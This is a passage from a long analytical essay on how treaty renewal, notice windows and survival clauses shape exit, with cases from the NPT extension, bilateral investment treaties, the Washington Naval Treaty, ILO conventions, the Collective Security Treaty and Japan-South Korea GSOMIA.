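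Their claim about a large majority combines two positions. Most parties did want faster disarmament, but far fewer were willing to risk the treaty to get it. Dhanapala concluded from his private talks that most governments favored indefinite extension and that many of them also wanted "a lot more." Rauf and Johnson found that many had decided for their own security reasons that the treaty should last, and that repeated American and allied approaches irritated some of them. These countries did not want their neighbors to acquire nuclear weapons either.

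The United States thus seems to have won the duration that a majority would accept without making the binding promises on disarmament that a majority would have liked. The rule contributed to this by letting a simple majority of the parties decide how long the treaty would last, while allowing the nuclear powers to veto any new obligation on themselves. Even a large majority for disarmament could express itself only by refusing to extend a treaty it wanted to keep.

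Rolling periods would have left that majority with more influence. Malaysia argued that they would in effect extend the treaty indefinitely, while giving the parties a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers every twenty-five years. Under a "green light" rule, the treaty would have continued in 2020 unless a majority of the parties voted against it. But each deadline could have encouraged governments to prepare for the treaty's end. A country that suspected its neighbor of waiting for 2020 might have started its own preparations years earlier.

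### No single veto, and no unwilling leading state

If Article X.2 had required unanimity, Syria could have ended the treaty by refusing to extend it. Syria wanted Israel to join, which neither the United States nor the other parties could bring about in four weeks. Nigeria and Malaysia could have demanded a disarmament timetable, and any of the other 175 parties could have set its own conditions. Under the majority rule, the Arab states got a resolution without legal force, and the majority could have extended the treaty without granting even that. They got it because Dhanapala and the main powers wanted to avoid a vote, which gave the minority back some of the bargaining power that the rule had taken away.

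The majority rule therefore protected the treaty from small groups of dissatisfied members. But the most powerful state was on the majority's side and did not want to be free of the treaty's limits. Those limits are light for the United States, which may keep its nuclear weapons, and heavy for most other parties. The end of the treaty would have hurt the United States, because more nuclear-armed countries would have reduced its military advantage.

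The rule does not fully explain the result either. The United States brought delegations to New York, gathered votes and pressed doubtful governments. If it had opposed extension, it could have used the same means to keep supporters below the 90 votes they needed. Its allies might not have signed Canada's list, it would have sent Mexico the opposite message, and absent countries would have helped it. A majority of all parties is hard to reach when a powerful government works against it. Without that majority, the treaty would have ended under a red-light rule, or if Gandhi was right about deadlock.

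Suppose instead that 111 countries had extended the treaty over American objections. The United States would have been bound as firmly as Malaysia despite its vote, since it had agreed to the same article. It could still have invoked Article X.1, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), written by two of the treaty's negotiators, analyzes this clause, which North Korea later invoked.

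Each party decides for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, so a majority extension could have held an unwilling United States for only about three months. If extension had required mutual consent, the United States could have let the treaty lapse by doing nothing, as it did with New START. After a majority extension, it would have had to announce its withdrawal and explain to 177 other parties why a treaty that most of them wanted to keep had become a threat to its supreme interests.

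## Bilateral investment treaties: tacit renewal and missed deadlines

A bilateral investment treaty commits two governments to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriated property. Most of these treaties also let an investor bring a claim against the host government before international arbitrators instead of in the country's own courts.

Unlike New START, most bilateral investment treaties continue if neither government acts. Governments had signed 2,865 bilateral investment treaties by the end of 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD).

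### Two ways to continue

Most investment treaties start with a fixed term of ten or fifteen years. UNCTAD's 2013 note *International Investment Policymaking in Transition* describes the two usual arrangements for what happens when that term ends.

Some treaties renew for successive fixed periods, and the deadline for notice of termination usually falls six or twelve months before each period ends. The 1990 treaty between Bangladesh and Italy has a first term of ten years, after which it "shall be tacitly renewed for further periods of 5 years" unless one side gives notice a year before the expiry date. The treaty entered into force on September 20, 1994, so the deadlines for notice have fallen on September 20 of 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023.

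Other treaties continue indefinitely after the first term, and either party can then end them at any time by giving notice. Under the 2012 treaty between Gabon and Turkey, a party that gives a year's notice can leave "at the end of the initial ten-year period or at any time thereafter".

UNCTAD estimated in 2013 that about 80 percent of investment treaties allow termination at any time after the first term, and that most of the rest renew for fixed periods. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, found fixed renewals to be much more common. They classified the exit clauses of 2,519 treaties signed between 1959 and 2018:

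| When a party can end the treaty | Share of treaties |
|---|---|
| At any time from the start | 3 percent |
| At any time after the first term | 49 percent |
| Only in a recurring notice window | 35 percent |
| Other | 13 percent |

The two counts cover different sets of treaties. UNCTAD looked at treaties in force and, where it did not have the text, estimated the clauses from a sample of more than 300 treaties. Huikuri and Shim read every treaty they counted, including some that have since ended, so their figures are probably a better guide to what governments have signed.

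Huikuri and Shim also calculated how long each treaty would bind a government that ratified it and gave notice the next day, counting the first term, the notice period and any survival clause. The results ranged from six months to 51 years. Democracies that export capital tended to get longer commitments from less democratic partners, which they presumably trusted less to respect foreign property. There was no such pattern when the capital exporter was an autocracy. Huikuri and Shim treated the larger economy in each pair as the exporter, which is only roughly accurate.

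### What a missed deadline costs

Suppose a treaty enters into force on January 1, 2012. It has a ten-year term, renews for ten years at a time, requires twelve months' notice, and has a survival clause that protects existing investments for ten years after the treaty ends.

The first term ends on January 1, 2022, so a government that wants to leave then must give notice by January 1, 2021. If it misses that deadline, the treaty binds it until January 1, 2032, and the survival clause protects existing investments, including those made during the extra ten years, until January 1, 2042.

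The table compares this treaty with one that has the same terms but allows termination at any time after the first ten years.

| Renewal clause | Notice given | Treaty ends | Existing investments protected until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at a time | January 1, 2021 | January 1, 2022 | January 1, 2032 |
| Ten years at a time | March 1, 2021 | January 1, 2032 | January 1, 2042 |
| Any time after the first term | March 1, 2021 | March 1, 2022 | March 1, 2032 |

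A government that gives notice two months late is bound for an extra ten years under the first clause and an extra two months under the second. Real treaties can renew for even longer: Huikuri and Shim cite the 2008 treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union, which would renew for another twenty years if a government missed its notice window.

Even a government that tracks the deadlines has to wait. If it decides to leave at a random point in a ten-year period, it will be out one to eleven years later, or six years later on average. Under the other clause it would be out in one year. A government that holds office for four years has a 40 percent chance of a deadline falling in its term. Some clauses allow it to send notice years early, but its successor could withdraw the notice before it took effect.

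A government that has missed the deadline can still leave early if the other government consents, but the other may refuse or ask for something in return.

### Four governments that left

Many developing countries signed investment treaties in the 1990s to attract foreign capital, and some changed their minds as investors began to win large claims. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021. India accounts for 75 of them, Ecuador for 25 and Indonesia for 21.

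South Africa's terminations were the most visibly tied to treaty deadlines. In September 2012 it notified Belgium and Luxembourg that it would not renew their treaty, which was due to expire in March 2013. It said it would end its treaties with other European countries too. According to UNCTAD, most of these were reaching their notice windows and would have been extended for ten years or more if South Africa had missed them.

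Ecuador ended nine investment treaties in 2008, eight with other Latin American and Caribbean countries and one with Romania. In March 2013 President Rafael Correa announced that Ecuador would end the rest. Ending the treaties was popular in Ecuador. Correa had campaigned against the protection they gave foreign companies, and his party won a large majority in parliament.

In March 2014 the law firm HSF Kramer passed on a report from the Dutch embassy in Jakarta that Indonesia might end all of the more than 60 investment treaties it had signed. In May 2015 Indonesia announced that it would not renew its treaty with Singapore, then its largest foreign investor, when the term ended on June 20, 2016. Singapore's trade ministry reassured companies that investments made before that date would keep their protection until June 20, 2026.

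India ended treaties with dozens of partners within a short time, including many European countries in 2017. It published a new model treaty in the same period and invited its partners to renegotiate on that basis. New agreements have come slowly. WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026) describes India's 2026 treaty with Israel as its first with a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, since it overhauled its treaties between 2015 and 2017.

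*Ending Investor State Dispute Settlement mechanisms* (2026) lists these four countries and Bolivia as having ended, or let lapse, most or all of their treaties with investor arbitration. It is a policy paper that urges other developing countries to leave the system.

Few governments have ended investment treaties recently. UNCTAD counts nine investment agreements that ended in 2025, including trade agreements with investment provisions. New agreements replaced three, governments ended three unilaterally and two by consent, and one expired. By the end of that year, at least 600 agreements had ended and at least 2,661 were in force.

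### Cancelling the survival clause by consent

In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case known as *Achmea*, that the arbitration clause in an investment treaty between two member states was incompatible with EU law. In May 2020, 23 member states signed a single agreement to end the investment treaties among themselves. The European Commission then took legal action against Finland and the United Kingdom, which had not signed, as HSF Kramer reported. (EU law still applied to the United Kingdom that year, during its transition out of the Union.)

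If the 23 states had each given notice under the old treaties, survival clauses would have let existing investors keep bringing claims for years. The agreement therefore cancelled those clauses along with the treaties. It also cancelled the survival clauses of some treaties that member states had already ended, since those clauses might still have been in force.

The states had good reason to cancel the survival clause explicitly, because doing so makes it harder for an investor to argue that the clause still applies. UNCTAD noted in 2013 that lawyers had not settled whether a survival clause applies when both parties agree to end a treaty or only when one of them leaves, and that the answer may depend on the clause's wording. UNCTAD's *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025) found explicit cancellations in 94 percent of terminations by consent, based on 206 agreements for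 which it had information.

A survival clause keeps protecting existing investments after a treaty ends. A government that terminates the treaty unilaterally cannot cancel the clause without the consent of the other government, usually the one whose companies have invested. By the end of 2024, 52 percent of the agreements that had ended without a replacement had ended by consent, 43 percent by unilateral notice and 4 percent by expiry. Nearly all the terminations by consent were between developed economies, while 94 percent of the unilateral terminations and expiries involved a developing country. The survival clause has therefore mostly constrained developing countries.

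The EU agreement would be hard to copy elsewhere because its signatories had a court ruling against their treaties, an institution that could sue those who refused to sign, and a shared body of law that still protected investors after the treaties ended. India and the Netherlands, for example, shared none of these.

### Unilateral exit as a bargaining move

A long survival clause should discourage a government from ending a treaty unilaterally, since it gets little relief from its obligations for years. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, argues that the clause can also help that government bargain. When Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore, Singaporean companies already in Indonesia kept their protection, but companies that invested later had none. This gave Singapore a reason to negotiate a new treaty quickly, and Indonesia could offer one on terms it preferred. The two countries signed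 a new treaty in 2018, while the old survival clause was still in force.

Wu expects a government to use this tactic when its country is becoming more attractive to investors, because companies then have fewer equally good alternatives. To test the idea, Wu collected 473 treaties among 112 countries, spanning fifty years. All allowed unilateral termination, and each had either a survival clause of stated length or none. Governments had ended 160 of them unilaterally.

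The statistical test compared unilateral termination with other ways of changing a treaty's status, such as consent or replacement. Wu measured a country's appeal by its World Bank Ease of Doing Business ranking. In the simplest model, each place the poorer country had climbed raised the odds of unilateral termination by about 7 percent, so a ten-place rise roughly doubled them. The effect was strongest where the poorer country's economy was growing faster than its partner's.

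This is weak evidence about survival clauses, for several reasons:

- The regressions used only 138 or 121 observations.
- The main regressions do not include the length of the survival clause. They link unilateral exit to a better ranking, whatever the clause provides.
- The paper is inconsistent on the central point. Its abstract links unilateral exit to survival clauses that pose a longer-term threat to investment, while its introduction reports the strongest effect where the clause is short.
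- The outcome variable is how a treaty changed. The results cannot show whether a survival clause deterred governments from leaving in the first place.

Wu's 160 unilateral terminations also come close to the 176 that Huikuri and Shim count among all investment treaties. The sample therefore seems to contain most of the treaties that governments terminated unilaterally but only a small share of those they kept, which would make unilateral termination look far more common than it is.

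The Indonesian case is more persuasive than the regressions. Indonesian officials said openly that they wanted new treaties, and that a partner would have to negotiate one for protection to continue. But Singapore depended heavily on the Indonesian market, and the partner of a smaller or poorer host country might have been in no hurry to negotiate.

### Inattention, the calendar or the survival clause?

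Treaties that renew by default can outlive the reasons for having them. In September 2026, 17 EU countries still had investment treaties with Russia, 16 treaties in all because Belgium and Luxembourg share one. Powers (2026) writes in *Bonfire of the treaties* that most of them date from the end of the Cold War and that governments had largely forgotten them until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russians under EU sanctions have since brought claims under the treaties, including nine arbitrations against Belgium.

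Inattention explains why these treaties lasted until 2022 better than why they have lasted since. In December 2025, Belgium's prime minister called for every EU country to end its treaty with Russia, but by September 2026 only Lithuania had done so. Other governments want to leave together so that Moscow cannot single one out for retaliation. Raiffeisen, an Austrian bank that lost 2.1 billion euros to a Russian seizure, opposes leaving because the treaties might still offer companies a last resort. *The Baltic Treaty Challenge* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland asked the European Commission on November 2, 2026, to coordinate an exit.

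It is hard to tell how often governments miss a window by mistake. In its warning about missed windows, UNCTAD names no government that did so. A treaty renews whether the government forgot the date or was content to let it continue, and officials have little reason to publicize an oversight. Such mistakes are probably most common in small ministries that manage many treaties with different dates.

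Renewal deadlines restrict termination under only some treaties. According to UNCTAD, by the end of 2013 parties could at any time end more than 1,300 investment treaties, about 45 percent of the total. In the illustrative treaty with ten-year renewals, the deadline adds an average of five years to the one-year notice period that a government would face anyway.

Survival clauses, which protect existing investments after a treaty ends, affect more treaties than tacit renewal does. Most treaties have one. It usually lasts longer than a renewal term, and some last twenty-five years. The clause applies whether the government ends the treaty during a fixed notice period or at a time of its choosing. If a treaty that India ended in 2017 had a fifteen-year survival clause, existing investors could bring claims under it until 2032.

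Automatic renewal does little to stop a determined government from ending the treaty itself. India, Ecuador, Indonesia and South Africa all left treaties once they had decided to, and the notice periods delayed them by months or a few years. India alone ended 75 treaties.

Besides leaving their treaties, these governments wanted to stop investors from suing them, but for existing investments they had to wait for the survival clauses to run out. Indonesia announced its decision on the Singapore treaty in 2015, and its obligations to existing investors were due to last until 2026. The four countries are also a poor sample for judging how well the renewal clauses work, because people notice the governments that leave. A government that wanted to leave in 2014, found that its next window opened in 2019, and had lost interest by then would not appear in any count of terminations.

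Comparing exit rates under the two renewal clauses would help to settle this. Huikuri and Shim's data would be a good starting point, but they study why governments choose one clause over another, and on exit they remark only that flexible clauses do not necessarily make it more likely. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that governments accept strict clauses mainly in treaties they never expect to leave.

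Governments may also stay in treaties to avoid losing investment. Huikuri and Shim cite research showing that investors reduce or reroute their investment when a country ends its treaties. India and Indonesia could take that risk more easily than most countries because they had large markets that companies did not want to miss.

The survival clause is effective largely because private companies can enforce it. An investor who loses a factory can go to arbitration without asking its own government, and investors had brought 1,463 arbitration cases by the end of 2025. If only governments could bring claims, they might drop them to keep good relations, and a government that had left the treaty could more easily ignore its obligations for the remaining years.

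## Naval limits, alliances and labor conventions: minimum terms and windows for leaving

India's investment treaties were each between two governments, so a notice from India was enough to end each one. The drafters of a treaty with three or more parties must also decide whether one party's notice ends it for everyone or only for that party. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from any one of the five powers ended the treaty for all of them. Notice under a convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labor standards, releases only the state that gives it.

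The naval treaty and the labor conventions both set a minimum commitment, which was more than thirteen years for the naval powers and is usually ten years for ILO members. After that, the naval powers could give notice on any day, while most labor conventions allow it only during one year in every ten.

### Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922, to stop a race to build battleships. It limited each power's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than eight inches. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of them could start building a new capital ship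 until November 1931.

Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, thought mutual limits could benefit Japan because the United States would have to reduce its own fleet.

The treaty took effect on August 17, 1923. Article XXIII, in the text that the online library ibiblio reproduces, set these rules on how long it would last:

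1. The treaty would stay in force at least until December 31, 1936.
2. If no power had given notice two years before that date, the treaty would simply continue.
3. Any power could then end it by giving two years' notice.
4. A notice from one power would end the treaty for all five.
5. All five had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

The treaty could therefore end no earlier than December 31, 1936, and without a notice the limits would have continued into 1937. It also had no notice window that a government could miss. If a power had given notice on January 31, 1935, a month after the cutoff for ending the treaty in 1936, the treaty would have ended on January 31, 1937. Under an investment treaty that renews for ten years at a time, the same delay could keep a government bound for another ten years.

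The Four-Power Treaty, from the same conference, dealt with the Pacific islands of the United States, Britain, France and Japan and had similar terms. It ran for ten years and then continued until a party ended it on twelve months' notice, according to the text in the *Directory and Chronicle 1922* (1922).

The naval treaty gave a dissatisfied power two other options. Under Article XXI, a power could call a conference if it thought that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security, but any amendment needed the agreement of all five. Under Article XXII, a power at war could notify the others and suspend most of its obligations until the war ended. The others would then consult on temporary changes, and if they failed to agree, each of them could suspend its obligations too.

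### Japan's notice of December 1934

By 1934 Japan no longer accepted a lower limit than the two largest navies. On December 29, two days before the cutoff, Ambassador Hirosi Saito gave the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, notice under Article XXIII. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints its wording, under which the treaty would "cease to be in force after the 31st December, 1936".

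Japan announced in March 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, but it had no reason to give notice under the naval treaty that year. The limits would still have lasted until the end of 1936, and early notice would only have warned the other navies.

Saito also delivered a message explaining the decision, the text of which is in the U.S. State Department's *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan said it wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed, so it was "constrained to act singly". Japan also said it had no intention of expanding its navy.

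A joint notice would have had the same legal effect as Japan's own, since notice from one government was enough to end the treaty. But sharing the notice would have helped Japan politically, because nobody could have singled it out as the government that ended naval arms control.

Hull accepted the notice with regret and did not dispute Japan's right to give it. The U.S. State Department's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934) quotes him as saying that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". This was not quite accurate, because the treaty would have continued without renewal. But it shows how little the legal form protected the treaty. The text allowed Japan's notice, so the other parties could complain only about the policy.

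The UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, which lists each signature, ratification and exit, records only Japan's denunciation, but the other four parties were not necessarily all content with the limits. *Full Security*, a New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, described the French attitude to the news as "so much the better". France had been allowed a third of the British tonnage. If one party's notice ends a treaty for everybody, a government that would welcome the end can avoid blame by waiting for another to give notice.

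### What followed the notice

Some naval limits would have ended even if Japan had not given notice. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, had added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and its Article 23 (held by the National Library of New Zealand) ended most of them on December 31, 1936. Its rules on aircraft carriers were to last as long as the Washington treaty, and its Part IV, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, had no time limit. Without Japan's notice, the limits on battleships and carriers would have continued into 1937, but those on smaller warships would have lapsed unless the powers replaced them.

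The powers met in London in December 1935, just inside the one-year deadline for a conference. Japan asked for the same upper limit for the largest navies, and left in January 1936 when the others refused. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March. It limited the size of individual ships and their guns and required the parties to tell each other about new ships before building them, but it did not limit total tonnage. It was to last until the end of 1942, with a conference in 1941 to draft a successor, according to the text in the National Library of New Zealand.

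Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after the Washington treaty ended. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons, while the treaty had limited battleships to 35,000. The treaty did not forbid design work, and the ship's designers had started while the limits still applied. The two-year notice period therefore delayed construction but left Japan free to prepare for it.

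The notice period also gave the other powers two years to negotiate and plan their own ships, knowing when the limits would end. By contrast, before New START lapsed in 2026, the United States and Russia could not be certain until the last day that its limits would end.

The limits probably would not have survived for long if Japan's notice had released only Japan. The United States would have had to stay within 525,000 tons while Japan built as much as it liked, and it could have given notice too within days. The 1936 treaty set some rules on the size of ships but no ceiling on their number, which suggests what the remaining powers were willing to keep among themselves once Japan had left. A different clause could have kept the old ratio in force between Britain and the United States by default, but both needed freedom to respond to Japan.

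### The labor conventions: one year in ten

The ILO's members adopt conventions on subjects such as working hours, child labor and safety, and each government then decides whether to ratify. The organization's constitution has no rule on leaving a convention. Each convention has its own, in a set of standard final articles that the ILO repeats with few changes, as ITCILO's *Final provisions of Conventions* explains. (ITCILO is the ILO's training center.)

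Article 11 of the Worst Forms of Child Labor Convention of 1999 (Convention 182), reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law in *Worst Forms of Child Labor Convention*, sets the usual terms for leaving. A state may denounce the convention once ten years have passed since it first entered into force. If it does not do so within the following year, it "will be bound for another period of ten years", after which the same window opens again. A denunciation takes effect a year after the ILO registers it.

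Convention 182 entered into force on November 19, 2000. The windows so far were:

| Window opened | Window closed | A state that gave notice on the first day was out by |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2010 | November 19, 2011 | November 19, 2011 |
| November 19, 2020 | November 19, 2021 | November 19, 2021 |

The next window for leaving opens on November 19, 2030. The ten years run from the date the convention first took effect, so every party has the same windows, regardless of when it joined. Myanmar ratified in December 2013 and could have given notice in November 2020, less than seven years later.

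In practice, the ILO treats the window for leaving as the first year of each new ten-year period, so the cycle stays at ten years, according to ITCILO's *Content of final provisions*, a manual on how the ILO drafts conventions. The article could also mean that each new period begins when the window closes, which would make the cycle eleven years.

A government that decides to leave while the window is open will be out a year after giving notice, but one that decides the day after the window closes has to wait nine years for the next window and another year for its notice to take effect. If the decision comes at a random point in the cycle, the average time from decision to exit is about five years. That is a year less than under an investment treaty that renews for ten years at a time and requires a year's notice.

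ILO conventions from 1919 to 1927 also had an initial period, normally ten years, but a state could give notice at any time after it. In 1928 the ILO's conference decided that this made the system of mutual obligations precarious, and it introduced the repeating cycle. Some early cycles lasted five years, but from 1933 most lasted ten. The notice period has been one year since 1919.

### Who has left labor conventions

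Few governments have used the windows. Between 1938, when a state first denounced a convention, and December 2004, the ILO registered 118 "pure" denunciations against 7,245 ratifications, or about one for every sixty. The count excludes cases in which ratifying a newer convention automatically ended a state's obligations under an older one.

Convention 89 of 1948 had more denunciations than any other, 21 of the 118. It required governments to ban night work by women in industry, and by the 1990s many governments regarded such bans as discrimination. In July 1991 the European Communities' Court of Justice ruled in *Stoeckel* that a member state could not ban night work by women if it let men do the same work. France, for example, was bound by both the convention and European law, which now conflicted.

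Convention 89 had entered into force in February 1951, so its windows for leaving opened every ten years from February 1961, and the fourth was open when the court ruled. France gave notice in February 1992, the window's last month, and was no longer bound a year later. If it had missed the deadline, it could not have left before February 2002. Belgium, which had the same problem, gave notice the same month. The convention remained in force for the other parties.

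The low number of exits is only weak evidence that the windows keep states in. A government that dislikes a labor convention can often stay a party and do little to comply, because the ILO mostly relies on reporting and public criticism. Some governments also ratify only what their laws already require. A better test would compare exits from the conventions of 1919 to 1927, which states can leave at any time after the initial period, with exits from later ones that have windows. The ITCILO manual does not break down the 118 exits in this way.

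No state left Convention 182 during its first two exit windows. In 2020 it became the first convention that every ILO member had ratified, and 187 states were parties in March 2026. Formally leaving a ban on child slavery and child prostitution would badly embarrass a government, which probably deters exit more than the limits on when states can leave.

### The Collective Security Treaty: six stayed and three left

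A labor convention protects workers inside each country, so it can still function when one state leaves. An alliance depends more on its membership, but the post-Soviet Collective Security Treaty survived the loss of a third of its parties.

Governments signed the Treaty on Collective Security in Tashkent in May 1992. Under Article 4, an attack on one party counts as an attack on all, and the others must help. The treaty entered into force on April 20, 1994, with nine parties: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Article 11's only sentence on duration, in the United Nations' *Treaty on collective security* (1995), made the treaty last "for five years with further prolongation". It does not specify who had to agree to the prolongation or what would happen if some parties refused.

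Uzbekistan announced in early 1999 that it would let its membership in the Tashkent collective security pact end when the term expired in April. *Tashkent Quits “Tashkent” Pact on Collective Security* (1999), from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Uzbekistan had already stayed away from a meeting in Moscow about the extension. Azerbaijan and Georgia took the same position. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the other six presidents signed a protocol on April 2 extending the treaty for another five years, and the three refused.

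Russia still hoped that the three would change their minds, and on April 20, the day the term expired, it held a meeting where they could have added their signatures. They did not attend and were outside the treaty from then on, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Collective Security Treaty Shrinks, GUAM Set to Grow*. Georgia and Azerbaijan already belonged to GUAM, a group of former Soviet states that cooperated outside Russian influence, and Uzbekistan was about to join it.

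Azerbaijan, Georgia and Uzbekistan left with very little legal difficulty by letting the term run out. Article 11 also allowed withdrawal, but only on six months' notice and after a party had fulfilled its obligations in connection with leaving. Expiry also let the three leave together on a date the treaty had set for everyone, which Japan had wanted in 1934 and failed to arrange. An expiry date gives dissatisfied parties an occasion to act together, so none has to leave first.

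Expiry also gave the states that stayed a chance to bargain. Kazakhstan signed the protocol but said publicly that it would remain a member only if the treaty was revised, and the six opened talks on "adaptation".

The parties treated extension under Article 11 of the Collective Security Treaty as a choice for each state. The six that signed stayed bound to one another, and the three that refused lost their membership but could not stop the rest. If the parties had interpreted Article 11 as requiring unanimity, any of the three could have ended the alliance for everyone. The treaty remains in force, with amendments from 2010, as the basis of the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO). The CSTO's *Collective Security Treaty* (2012) has the amended text.

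The alliance could survive these departures because Russia, which supplied most of its military strength, was among the six. The promise of help was still worth having without Georgia or Uzbekistan. If Russia had refused to sign and the other eight had extended the treaty, it would have stayed in force but offered much less protection. A rule that releases only the leaving state keeps a treaty useful as long as the states that matter most to the others stay.

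### South Korea's suspended notice

Japan and South Korea signed their agreement on sharing military intelligence, usually known as GSOMIA, in Seoul on November 23, 2016. Article 21, in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic*), sets a term of one year, which renews for a year at a time unless one side gives written notice ninety days in advance. A survival clause keeps secrets already exchanged under protection after the agreement ends.

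The one-year term was unusual. Yang, in *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization*, writes that South Korea's other agreements of this kind either have no term or last five years. The yearly deadline gave each government a regular chance to use the agreement in an unrelated dispute.

On August 23, 2019, just inside the ninety-day limit, South Korea gave notice that it would end the agreement. Its courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labor done before the end of the Second World War. Japan had then tightened controls on exports of chemicals that South Korean companies use to make computer chips, and removed South Korea from its list of favored trading partners.

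The United States, which was not a party, objected strongly because it relied on the two allies to cooperate against North Korea. CFJC Today's *In reversal, Seoul to keep Japan military intelligence pact* (2019) reports that on November 22, six hours before the agreement would expire, South Korea announced that it would suspend the effect of its notice. Japan had agreed to reopen talks on the export controls, though it had no immediate plan to ease them. South Korea also halted a complaint against Japan at the World Trade Organization.

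Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may revoke a notice of termination at any time before it takes effect. Revoking the notice would have renewed South Korea's intelligence agreement with Japan for a full year. South Korea wanted to keep the threat of termination available, so it suspended the notice instead, "on the condition the agreement can be terminated at any time", according to a presidential security official quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *South Korea reverses decision to suspend intelligence deal with Japan*. He said Japan had expressed its understanding.

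The agreement had no provision for suspending a notice of termination. Before August 2019, South Korea could leave only on November 23 of each year, with ninety days' notice. The agreement stayed in force after the suspension, but South Korea now claimed the right to leave on any day.

This arrangement lasted more than three years. In August 2020 the chairman of the South Korean parliament's defense committee described the agreement as "effectively valid" (The Asia Business Daily, *Defense Committee Chairman Min Hong-cheol*). South Korea, under a new president, restored the ordinary rule on March 21, 2023, by withdrawing both its notice and the suspension (The Asia Business Daily, *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'... All Public Notices from Moon Era Withdrawn*).

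The ninety days' notice mattered because the United States used the time to press South Korea to stay. Japan's two years' notice in 1934 gave the other four naval powers much longer, but they failed to change its mind. South Korea depended on the United States for its defense, while Japan did not depend on any of the four in that way and was leaving the treaty to get something it wanted for its own sake. A notice period seems to help only if some government has both a reason to object and the means to persuade the one that is leaving.

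### Whom a notice should release

| Treaty | When a party can leave | Notice | Whom it releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | From the end of 1936, on any date | Two years | All five powers | Japan's notice ended it |
| ILO Convention 182 | After giving notice in a window, one year in ten | One year | The state that gives notice | 187 parties in 2026 |
| Collective Security Treaty | By withdrawing, or by not signing an extension | Six months for withdrawal, none at the end of the term | The state that leaves | Three of nine left in 1999 |
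| Japan and South Korea | At the end of each year | Ninety days | Both, as there are only two | South Korea suspended its notice |

When one party's notice ends a treaty for everybody, each party has the same power as if it could veto renewal. Suppose the Washington treaty had been due to expire on December 31, 1936 unless all five powers agreed to extend it. Japan would have refused, and the limits would have ended for all five on the same day they actually did. Article XXIII did improve on such a rule, because it required two years' written notice and because a distracted or undecided government could not end the treaty by doing nothing.

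The risk that one party will end the treaty for all grows with the number of parties. If each party independently has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to leave at a given time, the risk is 41 percent with five parties and 88 percent with twenty. If a notice releases only the party that gives it, the expected loss in both cases is a tenth of the members. Real decisions are seldom independent, since one important departure can prompt others. Still, the comparison shows why a labor convention with 187 parties could hardly work under the naval rule.

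For arms limits, however, the naval rule is well justified. Norway's ban on child labor is still worth having if another country drops its own, but a limit on American battleships made sense to Washington only while Japan accepted one too. If the treaty had continued for the other four after Japan left, they would have remained bound by limits that no longer applied to the power they were most worried about.

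Windows make this problem worse. Suppose the naval treaty had used the ILO's cycle, with each notice releasing only the power that gave it, and Japan had given notice on the last day of the window. The United States could not have responded lawfully for nine years. Each navy would therefore have had a reason to give notice in every window, in case a rival did so at the last minute. The ILO's rule works for child labor conventions, but it could lead every party to leave an arms treaty in the first window.

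Drafters can avoid both problems by releasing only the party that gives notice and giving the others a short period in which to leave on the same date. Article XXII of the Washington treaty had a similar rule for wartime suspension. Under such a rule, Japan's notice in 1934 would have left the other four a few months to decide, and any who wanted to keep the limits among themselves could have done so without a new treaty. They might all have left anyway, given what they signed in 1936. But the limits would have continued by default, and France would have had to give its own notice to be free of them.

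The choice also changes what the leaving state gives up. When one notice ends a treaty for everyone, the state that gives it also frees its rivals. That should have worried Japan, because the United States could build far more ships, and Katō had accepted the ratio in 1922 partly to restrain the American fleet. Japan gave notice anyway. A leading state that expects to build faster than its rivals once the limits end loses less by freeing them, so the naval rule deters the strongest party least.

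## The Antarctic Treaty: an option to reopen the terms, with no expiry

The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, so its parties never have to renew it. Unlike parties to the naval treaty and the labor conventions, they have no general right to leave by giving notice at set times. Since 1991, each decision-making member has had the right to call a conference to review the treaty. If the conference adopted an amendment that did not enter into force in time, any party could leave.

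Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in December 1959, and it entered into force on June 23, 1961. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) allows states to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases and nuclear explosions, and no state may make a new territorial claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force.

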